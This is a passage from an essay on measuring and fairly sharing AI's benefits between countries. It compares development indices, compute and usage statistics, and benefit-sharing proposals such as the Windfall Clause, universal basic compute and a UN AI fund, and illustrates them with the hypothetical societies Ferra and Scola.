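UNDP has also started to measure people's relationship with nature, which the HDI leaves out. Its *Human Development Report 2026* (2026), released on 1 December, introduces a Nature Relationship Index for 152 countries and territories. The index assesses whether nature is accessible, respected and safeguarded, according to Xinhua's *Global human development progress hits historic low* (2026). Countries with the lowest HDI average 0.62 on the index and those with the highest average 0.61, while medium-HDI countries score lowest. People in poorer countries tend to live closer to nature and damage it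 less, and richer countries tend to protect habitats and provide more open space in cities.

By this measure, the richest and poorest groups of countries are almost level. UNDP publishes the new index alongside the HDI without merging them, so it does not have to decide how much weight to give forests relative to schooling. Readers who want an overall ranking have to choose the weights themselves.

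### Counting shortfalls instead of ranking lives

UNDP and a research centre at Oxford University publish the global Multidimensional Poverty Index (MPI), which uses household surveys to count people who fall short of basic standards. In 2025 it used ten indicators.

| Dimension | Indicators | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|
| Health | Nutrition, child mortality | 1/6 |
| Education | Years of schooling, school attendance | 1/6 |
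| Living standards | Cooking fuel, sanitation, drinking water, electricity, housing, assets | 1/18 |

Each indicator has its own cut-off. A household is deprived in years of schooling, for example, if none of its members has completed six years, and in cooking fuel if it cooks with wood, dung or coal. Everyone in a household counts as poor if the weights of its deprivations add up to at least one third. The MPI is the share of people who are poor multiplied by the average share of deprivations that poor people suffer.

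Suppose 200 people in a town of 1,000 are poor and are deprived, on average, in half of the weighted indicators. The town's Multidimensional Poverty Index (MPI) is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. If a programme brings electricity to all 200, who had none before, their average falls by electricity's weight in the index, one eighteenth, to about 0.444. The MPI then falls to about 0.089, even if all of them are still poor. This gives a government some reason to help the people furthest below the poverty line as well as those just under it.

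The MPI does not count advantages above its cut-offs, so it doesn't compare Ferra's factories with Scola's family life. A household cannot make up for hunger by owning a second motorbike. This is close to Nussbaum's view of thresholds. People with very different ideas of a good life could accept most of the ten indicators. In 2025 the index covered 109 countries and counted 1.1 billion people as poor. Xinhua reports that the number has now risen for the first time since measurement began in 2010.

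But the MPI still needs weights to decide who is poor. Consider one household with no electricity, clean water, decent toilet or clean fuel, and another that has all of these but includes a malnourished person and a child who has dropped out of school. The first household scores 4/18 and does not count as poor, while the second scores 6/18 and does. If living standards had half the total weight, and health and education a quarter each, the first household would score 4/12 and count as poor, while the second would score 2/8 and would not.

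Some of the cut-offs are also poorly suited to measuring who can benefit from AI. If the daughter who types for the nearly blind farmer finished six years of school, the MPI does not count their household as deprived in schooling. It does not count the power cuts either, because the house is connected to the grid. If the family cooks with wood, shares a latrine, has an earth floor and owns little besides a phone, it scores 4/18 and is not classed as poor. A fund that used the MPI to find people who could not benefit from AI would miss this household.

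Countries can adapt the method to their own priorities. India's national version adds maternal health and bank accounts to the ten global indicators. Local additions make the index more useful to the government that adopts it, but India's national figure is then not directly comparable with Colombia's. This is why UNDP also keeps a common global version.

### What governments have agreed to

Governments with very different political systems have accepted these common lists for at least some purposes. Zoundi, who works in UNDP's Human Development Report Office, reports that Brazil adapted the HDI to its municipalities to help local governments target social programmes better, and that Brunei has committed to measuring its quality of life by the index and aims to reach the world's top ten by 2035. In the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, Shen (2026), in *China enters very high human development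 group*, celebrates China's score of 0.813. These examples suggest that health, schooling and income also matter outside liberal democracies.

A government's praise for an index that ranks its country well is fairly weak evidence that it agrees with the index. In 2022, the Global Hunger Index, published by two European charities, ranked India 107th of 121 countries, and the Indian government called it an erroneous measure of hunger. A better test is whether governments accept a list when something valuable depends on it.

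The UN's category of least developed countries comes close to such a test. A UN committee reviews countries every three years using income per head, an index of health and education, and an index of economic and environmental vulnerability. Countries in the category can get duty-free access to many markets and more time to comply with patent rules. They usually leave after passing the thresholds on two of the three criteria at two reviews in a row. So governments use common criteria to allocate benefits, and these criteria cover much the same goods as the HDI. Governments also keep some discretion. A country joins only if it consents, and Ghana, Papua New Guinea and Zimbabwe have declined. The General Assembly can also give a country longer to prepare before it leaves.

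In 2015 all 193 UN member states adopted the Sustainable Development Goals, the longest list that governments have agreed on, with 17 goals and 169 targets on subjects from hunger to marine life. They did not give the goals weights or adopt a formula for combining them into one score. This probably made agreement easier, since governments that care mostly about growth could sign the same document as those that care mostly about forests. It also lets each government stress the goals on which it is doing well.

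In the UN's Pact for the Future, adopted in September 2024, governments asked for an expert group to recommend a limited number of indicators that go beyond gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what a country produces. The indicators must be "country-owned and universally applicable". The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, appointed the group in May 2025, and the economists Kaushik Basu and Nora Lustig chair it.

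If each country defines an indicator for itself, it can readily accept the indicator as its own, but the results may not be comparable across countries. A single worldwide definition allows comparisons but may not fit what people in a particular country care about. A practical compromise may be to agree on a few indicators with fixed definitions and let countries add others, as they do with the Multidimensional Poverty Index (MPI).

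In a 2023 policy brief, Guterres had already suggested measuring wellbeing and people's ability to shape their own lives, respect for life and the planet, and reduced inequality and greater solidarity. He justifies these dimensions mainly by citing commitments that governments have already made, such as the Sustainable Development Goals and human rights treaties, rather than by deriving them from a theory of what makes a life go well. This resembles Rawls's method of starting from ideas in a public culture, except that the culture here consists mostly of texts negotiated by governments. If a government objects to the list, a diplomat can reply that it has probably signed something similar, but that reply is much weaker for citizens whose government never consulted them.

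Zoundi warns that geopolitical and economic tensions are changing national priorities and could reverse progress in moving beyond GDP, and argues that the work needs political will as well as better statistics.

These cases count against the strongest version of Miller's metric problem. Governments can agree on lists of goods, and they sometimes use those lists to decide who gets help. But they have not discovered the correct weights. The HDI weights health, schooling and income equally by convention, and Costa Rica would do better under a different convention. The usual defence of equal weights is that all three dimensions matter and nobody has shown that one matters more. That is a reasonable way to settle a dispute without assuming that people in Kazakhstan and Costa Rica value the three equally. However, equal weights avoid the circles in the formal proofs only because they override local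 values.

### Four ways to measure a country's share of AI

AI has no equivalent of the HDI that most governments accept. Researchers and companies instead publish separate figures, most of which measure one of four things: the compute located in a country, the compute its people can rent or control, the share of people who use AI, and what AI costs relative to local income.

The location of AI computing power seems the simplest thing to measure. In 2025 the research institute Epoch AI estimated that about 75 per cent of the computing performance in its list of AI supercomputers was in the United States and about 15 per cent in China. The list covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's total, so the exact shares are uncertain, but there is little doubt that the United States leads.

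In *Position*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) describe a divide between a "Compute North" and a "Compute South". The North is a handful of rich countries that host the advanced chips companies need to train and run the best models. These countries have priority access to the chips and legal authority over them, while countries in the South have to rent. The Oxford researcher Vili Lehdonvirta and colleagues introduced the terms in 2024 with slightly different definitions. Their Compute South has data centres with chips better suited to running models than to training them, and countries with no such chips are in a "Compute Desert".

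Renting chips can be a reasonable choice. A hospital in Scola may not care where the chips that read its X-rays are, as long as the service is quick and reliable. Renting also spares a poor country the cost of buying hardware that may be obsolete in a few years. But the owner can raise the price or end the contract, and the government of the country where the chips are located can restrict who uses them.

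A country that hosts chips may not control them either. Suppose Ferra has a data centre with 100,000 advanced chips, but a foreign company owns it and sells 95 per cent of its capacity abroad. Scola has no chips but has a long contract to use 20,000 in another country.

| Measure | Ferra | Scola |
|---|---|---|
| Chips located in the country | 100,000 | 0 |
| Chips working for people in the country | 5,000 | 20,000 |
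| Chips that the country's own firms or government own | 0 | 0 |

Ferra is far ahead by location, and Scola is well ahead by use. Neither would have much control in a crisis, although Ferra could at least pass a law about the data centre or seize it. The last row matters because of Hoitink's concern about domination. It is also the hardest row to fill in for real countries, because companies rarely publish who has reserved which chips.

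Microsoft publishes the best-known estimates of AI use, which measure the share of working-age people who used a generative AI product during a given period. It bases them on data from devices that run its software and adjusts for other devices and for Internet access. For the second half of 2025, it estimated that share at about 16 per cent worldwide, about 25 per cent in the global North and 14 per cent in the global South.

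Anthropic's Economic Index uses a narrower measure, which divides a country's share of all Claude use by its share of the working-age population in the countries covered. A score of 1 means that the two shares are equal.

We can measure cost by comparing a common subscription price, $20 a month or $240 a year, with a country's output per person. The result depends heavily on the exchange rate. The HDI's figure for India, $10,332 per person, is adjusted for the low cost of rent and food there, and $240 is only 2.3 per cent of it. But low local prices don't reduce the cost of a subscription charged in dollars. At market exchange rates, India's output per person was about $2,700 in 2024, and $240 is nearly 9 per cent of that.

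### Five countries in different orders

The figures below are from 2024 and 2025 and cover the United States, China, Singapore, South Korea and India. AI use has been growing quickly, so they are a better guide to how results differ between measures than to where each country stands today.

| | Share of performance in Epoch AI's list, 2025 | Working-age people using AI, late 2025 (Microsoft) | Use of Claude relative to population, August 2025 (Anthropic) | $240 as a share of output per person, 2024 |
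|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 75% | 28% | 3.6 | 0.3% |
| China | 15% | 16% | Not offered | 1.8% |
| Singapore | Under 10% | 61% | 4.6 | 0.3% |
| South Korea | Under 10% | 31% | 3.7 | 0.7% |
| India | Under 10% | 16% | 0.3 | 8.9% |

India is at or near the bottom on every measure. Any sensible index would put it behind the United States.

The other pairs are harder to compare. The United States has most of the listed computing power, but the share of people who use AI is more than twice as high in Singapore. China has the second most computing power, but its share of people who use AI is only level with India's. A fund that measured shares by compute would therefore judge Singapore to need more help than China, and would reach the opposite conclusion if it used the share of people who use AI. Population explains part of this, since Singapore has about six million people and could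 never host as many chips as China. Dividing compute by population would help, but chips in Singapore may serve customers all over Asia, so compute per person would not show what Singaporeans get from them.

Even the two measures of use differ on the size of the gaps, though they rank Singapore, South Korea, the United States and India in the same order. Indians are a bit more than half as likely as Americans to use AI by Microsoft's count, but an average American of working age uses Claude about 13 times as much as an average Indian does by Anthropic's measure. Both could be correct. Microsoft counts anyone who used any AI product, including people who tried a free chatbot once or twice, whereas Anthropic measures how much people use its own model, which is popular with programmers. Many Indians may also use rival products.

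The cost column uses the same price for everyone, but actual prices often differ. In August 2025 OpenAI introduced a plan in India for 399 rupees a month, or less than $5, which lowers the annual cost there to about 2 per cent of output per person. Many models also have free versions. But the subscription price does not include a phone, a data plan or a battery for days without power, and most people in an unequal country earn less than the average output per person.

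These four measures track different things, not a single underlying level of access to AI. Compute located in a country best reflects industrial and military power, while the share of people using AI best reflects daily life. People in Ferra might reasonably want a fund to track the first, and people in Scola the second. Averaging all four into an index would fix how much each measure counts, settling this disagreement without either society noticing.

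### Language, quality and profit

Microsoft counts a person as a user in its figures whether the model helps them or wastes their time, so a farmer whose language the model handles badly counts as much as a city clerk. Measuring how much text people exchange with models could capture more. Companies count this text in tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write, but Irwin and colleagues point out that the same sentence can take a different number of tokens in another language. If the farmer's language needs three times as many tokens as the clerk's, an identical conversation would look like three times as much use, and would cost her three times as much if she paid by the token.

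Token counts are also hard to check. Irwin and colleagues explain that only the company running a model can see the whole process that generates an answer, so it can report more tokens than it used. They suggest that the cloud companies that own the chips verify the numbers. Without such a check, a measure based on tokens would not meet the demand for publicity made by Rawls's followers, because neither the farmer nor her government could confirm how much she had received.

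AI agents, which carry out tasks on a person's behalf, make a count of users even less informative. Irwin and colleagues borrow the idea of "agentic inequality", which covers whether people can get agents, how good the agents are, and how many each person can run. Half the people in each of two countries could be using AI, but with free chatbots in one country and teams of agents that do a day's work in an hour in the other. Any comparison should therefore include quality, but a good test would have to use tasks that matter locally. A model that writes excellent English contracts may be useless for settling a land dispute under customary law in Ghana.

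The World Bank's 2025 report on digital progress groups what countries need to use AI well into connectivity, compute, context and competency. Context includes data in local languages, and competency means people's skills. These four needs are much like Sen's conversion factors, though a country with good Internet connections and well-trained engineers might still choose, like Scola, to keep AI out of its classrooms.

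None of the four measures shows who keeps the profit. If a million people in a country each pay a foreign company $240 a year, $240 million leaves the country each year, but the figures for AI use record only a million users. The country may collect little of that money in tax. Irwin and colleagues note that multinational companies can avoid tax by moving ownership of software and other intangible assets to affiliates in low-tax countries. The United States and China, where most leading AI companies have their headquarters, have the first chance to tax the profits. Their national income also includes whatever profits their residents earn.

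Users can still benefit. A nurse who pays $240 and saves 100 hours of paperwork has probably gained far more than the price, and a free model can benefit people enormously without adding anything to their country's income. Measuring only profit would miss these gains, while counting users misses the money. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh would count both as material benefits, so a fair comparison between a country that uses AI and a country that owns it needs some estimate of what users gain, which nobody publishes for most of the world.

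## What current proposals would share, and whether compute is a suitable unit

People who propose ways to share AI's benefits rarely discuss the metric of justice, but they all have to name something to share, such as chips, subscriptions or money. Their choice shows what they think benefits people and whether they intend it for individuals or states. Several of the best-known proposals would distribute compute. If compute helps people whatever their aims, it might belong on Rawls's list of primary goods.

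### Resources, access or money

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) sorts what governments and companies could share into three classes: the resources developers use to build AI, access to finished AI systems, and the money AI earns.

Development resources include compute, skilled people, data and information about training methods. Several states could pay for a common pool of chips, as they pool money for particle physics at CERN, or a donor could pay part of a start-up's cloud bill. A data trust could license texts and recordings to developers for a percentage of their revenue. Developers gain first, and other people gain later if the developers build something useful. This approach assumes that people benefit most from AI that they or their neighbours can shape, such as a model for crop diseases that foreign companies ignore.

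Companies could widen access by charging less in poor countries, where a $20 monthly subscription costs at least a fifth of the average income. Governments could subsidise subscriptions, and developers could release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The idea behind these measures is that people benefit from AI by using it for their own tasks, whoever built it. Dennis and colleagues doubt that lower prices alone will achieve much, partly because some AI companies already sell at a loss and customers in rich countries could disguise their location to get the lower price.

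Money is the most flexible option, since recipients can spend it on compute, AI subscriptions or a new roof, so they may value it more than goods that cost the donor the same amount. But a summary of *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* on the publisher's website warns that money may do little for countries that want to take part in developing AI.

| What donors share | Typical units | Who receives it | How it should benefit people |
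|---|---|---|---|
| Development resources | Chip-hours, datasets, training places | Developers, universities, states | They can build AI that suits them |
| Access to AI systems | Subscriptions, tokens, downloads | Users, firms, public services | They can use AI for their own tasks |
| Financial proceeds | Dollars, company shares | Persons or governments | They can buy what they value |

The same scheme can look like a success or a failure depending on its purpose. Suppose a donor spends $100 million on cheap AI subscriptions for ten million people. This might greatly help economic growth but barely increase a country's control over its technology. A powerful state might care about neither and judge the scheme by how many governments support its foreign policy afterwards.

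Donors can also attach conditions. In an early example, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a "Frontier AI Collaborative" that would acquire or develop AI systems and distribute them to people the industry neglects. Membership could be an incentive for countries to accept stricter regulation or limits on military AI. Such an exchange may benefit everyone, but a country that receives models in return for a concession has gained less than the value of the models. A fund that recorded only what it handed out would overstate that country's share.

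### Packages and windfalls

Some proposals combine all three classes. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) defines benefit sharing as fair distribution of AI's gains, and fair access to them, "under conditions of safety". Its three pillars are redistributing economic gains, transferring technology and skills, and preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) lists mechanisms from a workshop that fed into this work, including compute credits from Indian supercomputers, open-weight models in many languages, and patent pools like those that widened access to medicines.

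A package makes sense because each of these goods is worth more alongside the others. But an auditor would struggle to compare a country that received patent licences with one that received compute credits. The safety pillar is even harder to count as part of a country's share. If controls on dangerous models prevent a pandemic, everyone is safer, and that safety can't be divided into shares. The controls may also leave some countries without models that others have.

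Efforts to value donations in kind may end up producing the index that philosophers could not agree on. T20's *Unlocking AI capacity in low and middle income countries* (2025), a brief from the think tanks that advise the G20, suggests frameworks that quantify the value of data, compute and expert time, so that donors could get credit for giving them. Such a framework would set an exchange rate between, for example, a week of an engineer's time and a thousand chip-hours, and countries would probably start using it to compare what they had received.

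The Windfall Clause is the best-known proposal for sharing money. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues suggested in 2019 that AI companies should promise, before they know who will get rich, to give away part of any enormous profits. In one illustration, a company would give nothing on profits up to 0.1 per cent of world output, 1 per cent of profits between 0.1 and 1 per cent of world output, and 20 per cent of profits between 1 and 10 per cent of world output.

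Suppose world output is $100 trillion and one company makes $2 trillion. Under the clause, it would owe nothing on the first $100 billion, $9 billion on the next $900 billion, and $200 billion on the last trillion. The total of $209 billion is about $26 for each person in the world. The clause sets how much a company gives, but it leaves open what a fair share should contain, whether cash, clinics or something else.

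Dennis and colleagues think companies might resist the clause because it conflicts with their duties to shareholders. OpenAI once had a similar arrangement, which capped investors' returns and would have sent any excess to a non-profit, but it dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025.

In Noema's *Here’s How To Share AI’s Future Wealth*, Saffron Huang and Sam Manning object to the Windfall Clause for a different reason. They fault both the clause and universal basic income, a regular cash payment to every citizen, for relying entirely on redistribution. They would spread assets and access before the wealth piles up. This seems wise, because a family that already owns shares or has useful skills does not have to wait for a rich company to keep its word. A fund should therefore look at what people own as well as what they receive each year, since two people with equal incomes have quite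 different prospects if one owns shares and the other depends on promised payments.

Some proposals have no individual recipients. Francesco Fuso Nerini, an Oxford researcher, argues in the Environmental Change Institute's *AI wealth should contribute environmental and development goals argues ECI researcher* that AI wealth should go towards global public priorities such as climate change and poverty. Spending on the climate would help most countries, but a low-lying island would gain far more than a country high in the mountains.

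### The proposed UN fund

The United Nations has spent more than two years discussing a fund for AI that would mostly share development resources. In September 2024, its advisory body on AI recommended the fund to "put a floor under the AI divide". The UN Secretary-General's report, *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), sets out a plan to start the fund with $1 billion to $3 billion, or less than 40 cents for each person in the world. Over two to four years, the fund would help a group of countries reach a minimum capacity in skills, compute, data and models, adopt a national AI strategy and take part in international cooperation.

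Guaranteed minimums avoid many of the problems of comparison, but this one applies to states rather than individuals. According to the report, the minimum is likely to be similar in scale across countries, at least at first. Suppose the fund divided $3 billion equally among 50 countries, including Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, and Ethiopia, with about 130 million. Each would get $60 million, or about $6,000 per person in Tuvalu and less than 50 cents per person in Ethiopia. Someone who thinks that people have equal claims could hardly call this division fair, though one reason for it is that even a small country needs a few experts and a data centre before it can do much with AI.

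The plan also ranks countries in five tiers, from "AI nascent" countries, which have weak infrastructure and few experts, to "AI developers", which train their own large models. This ranking suits Ferra, which wants to move up. Scola might want a small team that can buy good medical software and keep AI out of classrooms, and would then stay near the bottom by choice. The report does acknowledge that a country's path depends partly on its own long-term vision, and it recommends that the fund respond to demand. But it also suggests paying some grants only when countries reach agreed milestones. If the milestones count engineers and data centres, governments will have good reason to seek both, even if their people need something else.

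Progress on the fund has been slow. Guterres asked for the money at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 (UN News, *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund*, 2026). In July he promised to present recommendations for the fund soon (Global Issues, *Guterres*, 2026). He leaves office at the end of December (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026), so his successor will probably have to raise most of the money.

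The United States may not support the fund. Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) quotes the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, who warned in September that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The fund could go ahead without American money because contributions would be voluntary. One idea is for technology companies to donate between 0.01 and 0.05 per cent of the value of certain transactions. At the higher rate, $2 trillion of transactions would raise $1 billion.

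### Compute as everyone's share

In May 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested on the *All-In* podcast that the future might look more like universal basic compute than universal basic income. Everyone would get a share of the compute that runs a future model, and could use it, sell it or donate it to cancer research. In his February 2025 essay *Three Observations*, Altman raised the idea of a "compute budget" for everyone on Earth, but added that making AI extremely cheap might work just as well.

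By June 2026 the aim had changed again. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) say that OpenAI wants to give everyone a personal artificial general intelligence (AGI) to benefit from "in whatever way they choose". The tradable slice would be a kind of property that its owner could sell, whereas a personal AGI sounds more like a service whose value would depend on what OpenAI allowed it to do.

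Governments tend to discuss compute for countries instead. At a November 2026 summit in Barbados, participants called for shared regional pools of chips that would give every country a basic level of computing power, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends controlled flows of compute, algorithms, data and applications across borders.

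If the world had 40 million advanced chips for 8 billion people, an equal share would be one chip for every 200 people, or about seven minutes of chip time per person each day. At $2 an hour, that time would sell for about 24 cents a day, or $88 a year. This is at least a month's income for someone living on the equivalent of $3 a day, but it would cover only a few months of a $20 monthly subscription for a clerk in a rich city. Equal shares would also require everyone who now owns or rents the chips to give them up.

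### Whether compute is an all-purpose means

Compute has some of the features Rawls looked for. Developers can use it to train a new model, adapt an old one or run an application. The same chips could help a monastery translate manuscripts and a factory design engines. An auditor can measure chip-hours more easily than happiness. If owners can trade their compute, even people with no use for it get something from their share.

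Counting compute is complicated because an hour on an old chip does much less than an hour on a new one, and better software gets more out of both. A fund would have to decide what to hold constant. If it promised everyone a fixed number of operations, that amount might seem generous today but trivial in ten years. If it promised a fixed fraction of the world's compute, each share would grow with the total, but people would know little about what they could do with it. If it promised enough compute for 40 good answers a day, it would be using answers as the unit instead of compute.

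Compute is also nearly useless alone. Dennis and colleagues point out that developers need compute, data, talent and training methods together, so a large gift of any one may achieve little. Money is also worth little where there is nothing to buy, but the problem is milder because people with money can buy whichever missing good they need most. People with only compute have to sell some of it first.

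A further difficulty is that if people can easily resell compute at the full market price, a grant of compute becomes a cash transfer whose amount depends on that price. A grant of 100 hours at $2 an hour is worth $200 to anyone who would otherwise use fewer than 100 hours, because they can keep the hours they want and sell the rest. They would be just as well off if the fund gave them $200 and let them buy the hours they wanted.

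A person who owns a fixed fraction of the world's compute gains if chips become more valuable, which could give some protection to workers whose wages fall because of AI. Shares in AI companies offer similar protection. But poor people may sell either asset if they need money at once. Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies in 1992, and many people sold theirs for very little. A fund could prevent this by banning resale, but then a family that needed a roof would hold compute it could neither use nor sell.

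How much use people have for compute depends on how they live. An accountant might use up a huge allowance in a morning, while a herder, a nun or a violin teacher could lead an excellent life with almost none. People can also live well with almost no income, as members of some religious orders do. But income can buy food, land, books or free time, so it is useful in a wider range of lives than compute is.

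Compute does rather poorly on both of Rawls's grounds for including something on his list of primary goods. The first is that every rational person wants it. People who avoid AI would want compute only because they could sell it, so it qualifies only as a form of wealth, like gold or wheat. The second is that free and equal citizens need it, but most citizens can develop a sense of justice and revise their aims without compute.

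Politics might be an exception. Rawls held that citizens should have a roughly equal chance to influence political decisions, whatever their social class. Suppose lobbyists can use ten thousand AI agents to draft objections to a new law, while an ordinary citizen has none. Officials might never notice the citizen's letter. Equal citizenship could then require some access to compute. It could also require a limit on how many agents a lobbyist may use, which would probably cost less than providing compute.

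Compute seems to belong under income and wealth, where an index can count it at its price. It needs a separate entry only where money cannot buy it. For example, if export controls stop a country from buying chips at any price, its income overstates its people's options. A fund should then report compute separately or buy some for the country.

### Cash, access and AI literacy

Paige Benton, a philosopher in South Africa, argued in 2023 that AI literacy is a primary good. AI literacy roughly means understanding what AI systems do and being able to judge and use them sensibly. The argument starts from citizenship, as Rawls's later work does. People need some understanding of AI if it affects their opportunities and politics. We can put compute, cash, access and literacy to the same tests.

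| Test | Compute | Cash | Access to models | AI literacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serves many aims | Yes | Yes | Yes | To some extent |
| Easy to count | Yes, but chips age | Yes, after adjusting for prices | Users are, quality is not | Only roughly, through tests |
| Useful without other goods | No | Where there are markets | With power, a device and a suitable language | Partly |
| Recipient can sell it | If the rules allow | Already money | Rarely | No |
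| Useful to people who avoid AI | Only if they sell it | Yes | Hardly | Yes, as protection |

Cash does best overall. Its main weakness is that individuals cannot buy some of the things they need from AI on their own. If each speaker of a small language received a thousand dollars, none of them could pay alone for a model that works in their language. They would have to pool the money, which a government or fund can do more easily than a hundred thousand households can.

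Access to models is closer than compute to what most people want, since few have any use for a chip. But a company can change its model at any time, so two people with the same subscription may not have the same good a year later. Access also works better for setting a guaranteed minimum than for dividing equal shares. Once everyone can get reliable medical advice, it matters much less whether some people send the model ten times as many questions as others.

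Unlike compute, AI literacy is useful even to people who never use AI. A woman in Scola who doesn't use AI may still apply for a loan from a bank that does. It helps her to know that a model scored her application, that the model can be wrong, and that she can ask a person to review the decision. Benton's argument therefore has force even in a society that wants little to do with AI.

But understanding will not help her much without a legal right to appeal. People also have to relearn it as the technology changes, and a test that is fair in Ferra may cover products that nobody in Scola has seen. Rawls did not put ordinary literacy on his list either, relying instead on fair equality of opportunity to secure schooling. A fund could treat AI literacy the same way, as something schools should teach because people need it to use their rights and opportunities.

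### Letting Ferra and Scola choose

If societies value compute so differently, a fund could offer them a choice. Suppose it offers Ferra and Scola each a grant of either 500 million hours of compute or $1 billion. The fund buys compute in bulk at $2 an hour, so both options cost it the same. Ferra could not buy as much compute with the cash, because suppliers charge smaller buyers more. An auditor scores the gains out of ten, and each society weights the scores as before, with Ferra putting 80 per cent on industry and Scola 80 per cent on schooling and family time.

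| Grant | Ferra's gains (industry; schooling and family) | Ferra's own score | Scola's gains (industry; schooling and family) | Scola's own score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 8; 1 | 6.6 | 3; 2 | 2.2 |
| Cash | 6; 3 | 5.4 | 2; 7 | 6.0 |

If the fund sends compute to both, Scola wastes much of its grant. If it sends cash to both, Ferra gets less than it could. If each can choose, Ferra takes the compute and Scola takes the cash, and each gets the grant that is better by its own standards. The fund doesn't need to know their weights, and it spends no more than before. This is a strong argument for letting societies choose, and it would still apply if the fund's numbers were somewhat wrong.

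The fund cannot use choice to determine whose share is larger, because each society still has the larger share by its own weights: Ferra by 6.6 to 3.0, and Scola by 6.0 to 2.4.

Giving both societies the same menu does not remove the fund's need to compare results, because equal menus can be unfair. Suppose the fund keeps the compute option and cuts the cash to $500 million, which would bring Scola gains of 1 and 4. Scola scores this at 3.4 and still prefers it to compute. Both societies choose freely, and the result passes Dworkin's envy test because neither would swap packages with the other, but the fund has spent twice as much on Ferra as on Scola.

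To object, Scola has to appeal to a measure outside the menu. The obvious one is cost, which works well on the day of the grant. But if the price of compute doubled over the next year, Ferra would hold compute that cost $1 billion and now sells for $2 billion. Scola could ask for more cash, and Ferra could reply that it took a risk and that nobody would have compensated it if the price had halved. That reply is reasonable if both governments knew the risk when they chose. A fund would do well to decide in advance whether to compensate for price changes.

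The outcome also depends on who chooses between cash and compute. If Scola's government takes the cash, a student there who wanted to train a model gets nothing she can use. With 20 million people in each society, the fund could instead offer each person $50 or 25 hours of compute. The student could then take the hours while her uncle took the money. But 25 hours will not run a hospital's records system, so people would have to pool their grants for anything large, which would involve the government again. Many people would also be choosing between money, which they understand, and a technology they have never tried.

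### Dependence, extraction and control

Ferra might regret its choice for a reason the scores do not capture. If a foreign company supplies the donated compute through the cloud, Ferra is exposed to the kind of domination that worries Hoitink, and it could be much easier to bully than before even if it receives every hour the fund promised.

Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, object that benefit-sharing can mirror dependency, and that talking about benefits appears to deny the benefits' "extractive roots". They think current efforts are likely to strengthen the United States and China. In global health, they say, poorer countries have let researchers study their genetic resources but usually haven't received the resulting products in return. They see a similar pattern in space technology.

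The worry about dependence applies especially to compute. Dennis and colleagues see an advantage in donors being able to grant, adjust or withdraw cloud compute as needed. But this control leaves recipients dependent on donors, and Dennis and colleagues accept that powerful states could use benefit sharing for coercion. Cash is safer in this respect because donors can't take back a clinic that a country has already built with it, though they can still stop the next payment.

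A defender of a common list can reply that the list should include control over AI, because control is itself a good. Rawls's list includes the powers of offices and positions of responsibility, which is a precedent for counting authority as well as wealth. Many governments seem to want something similar. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that the summary of a July 2026 meeting, with delegations from 163 countries, stresses moving beyond access to AI and toward the capacity to develop, shape and govern it.

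To assess control, auditors could check, for example, how much notice a supplier must give before ending a service, and whether a hospital could move its records and tools to another supplier in time. In *Reducing Global Imbalances in AI*, Bioni, Pigatto and colleagues (2026) propose that the G7 group of rich democracies establish enforceable guarantees of lasting access to compute, data and models. Such a guarantee would make the same number of chip-hours worth more.

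It also matters where the model is hosted. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes two ways for allied countries to share an advanced model. Users could reach it directly through a central service, or the developer could transfer it to a licensed organisation in each country, which would then serve local users. A nurse might notice no difference day to day, but in a dispute the second arrangement would leave her country with a working copy. Open weights go further, since a company can't take back a model that people have already downloaded, though countries would still need chips to run it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says that open weights spread the capacity to develop and govern AI, as well as to benefit from it.

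Who controls the fund also matters. Tech Policy Press' *UN reaches consensus on AI now comes the hard part* warns that sponsors, particularly technology companies, could use their money to gain political influence or privileged access. The UN plan would put donors on the steering committee with representatives of the countries that receive grants. How many votes each side has may matter more to Scola than another $10 million.

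Adding control to the list has drawbacks. The fund would have to weigh one more good, and control is hard to weigh. Scola might have to choose between last year's model on its own computers and a much better one that a foreign company can withdraw. Giving a government control may also reduce its citizens' freedom, if officials use the model to read their messages. And a state that happily shares medical software may refuse to share anything that weakens its own position. *Sharing the AI Windfall* separates benefit-sharing from power-sharing partly for this reason, though it describes the line between them as fuzzy. Safety adds to the difficulty, because a developer that can withdraw a model can keep bullies and terrorists from using it.

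Control addresses concerns about dependence better than concerns about extraction. If a country's workers labelled the data and its mines supplied the metals, some of what it receives is payment for what it gave. A fund could record both what each country receives and what it supplied. If Ferra received compute worth $1 billion after supplying data worth $400 million, its net gain would be $600 million. The fund could use the framework that T20 proposes for valuing data and expert time, although T20 wants it for crediting donors. But market prices would probably understate what poor countries supplied. Kenya's data labellers presumably took their low wages because the alternatives were worse, and using those wages in the account would mean treating the bargain as fair.
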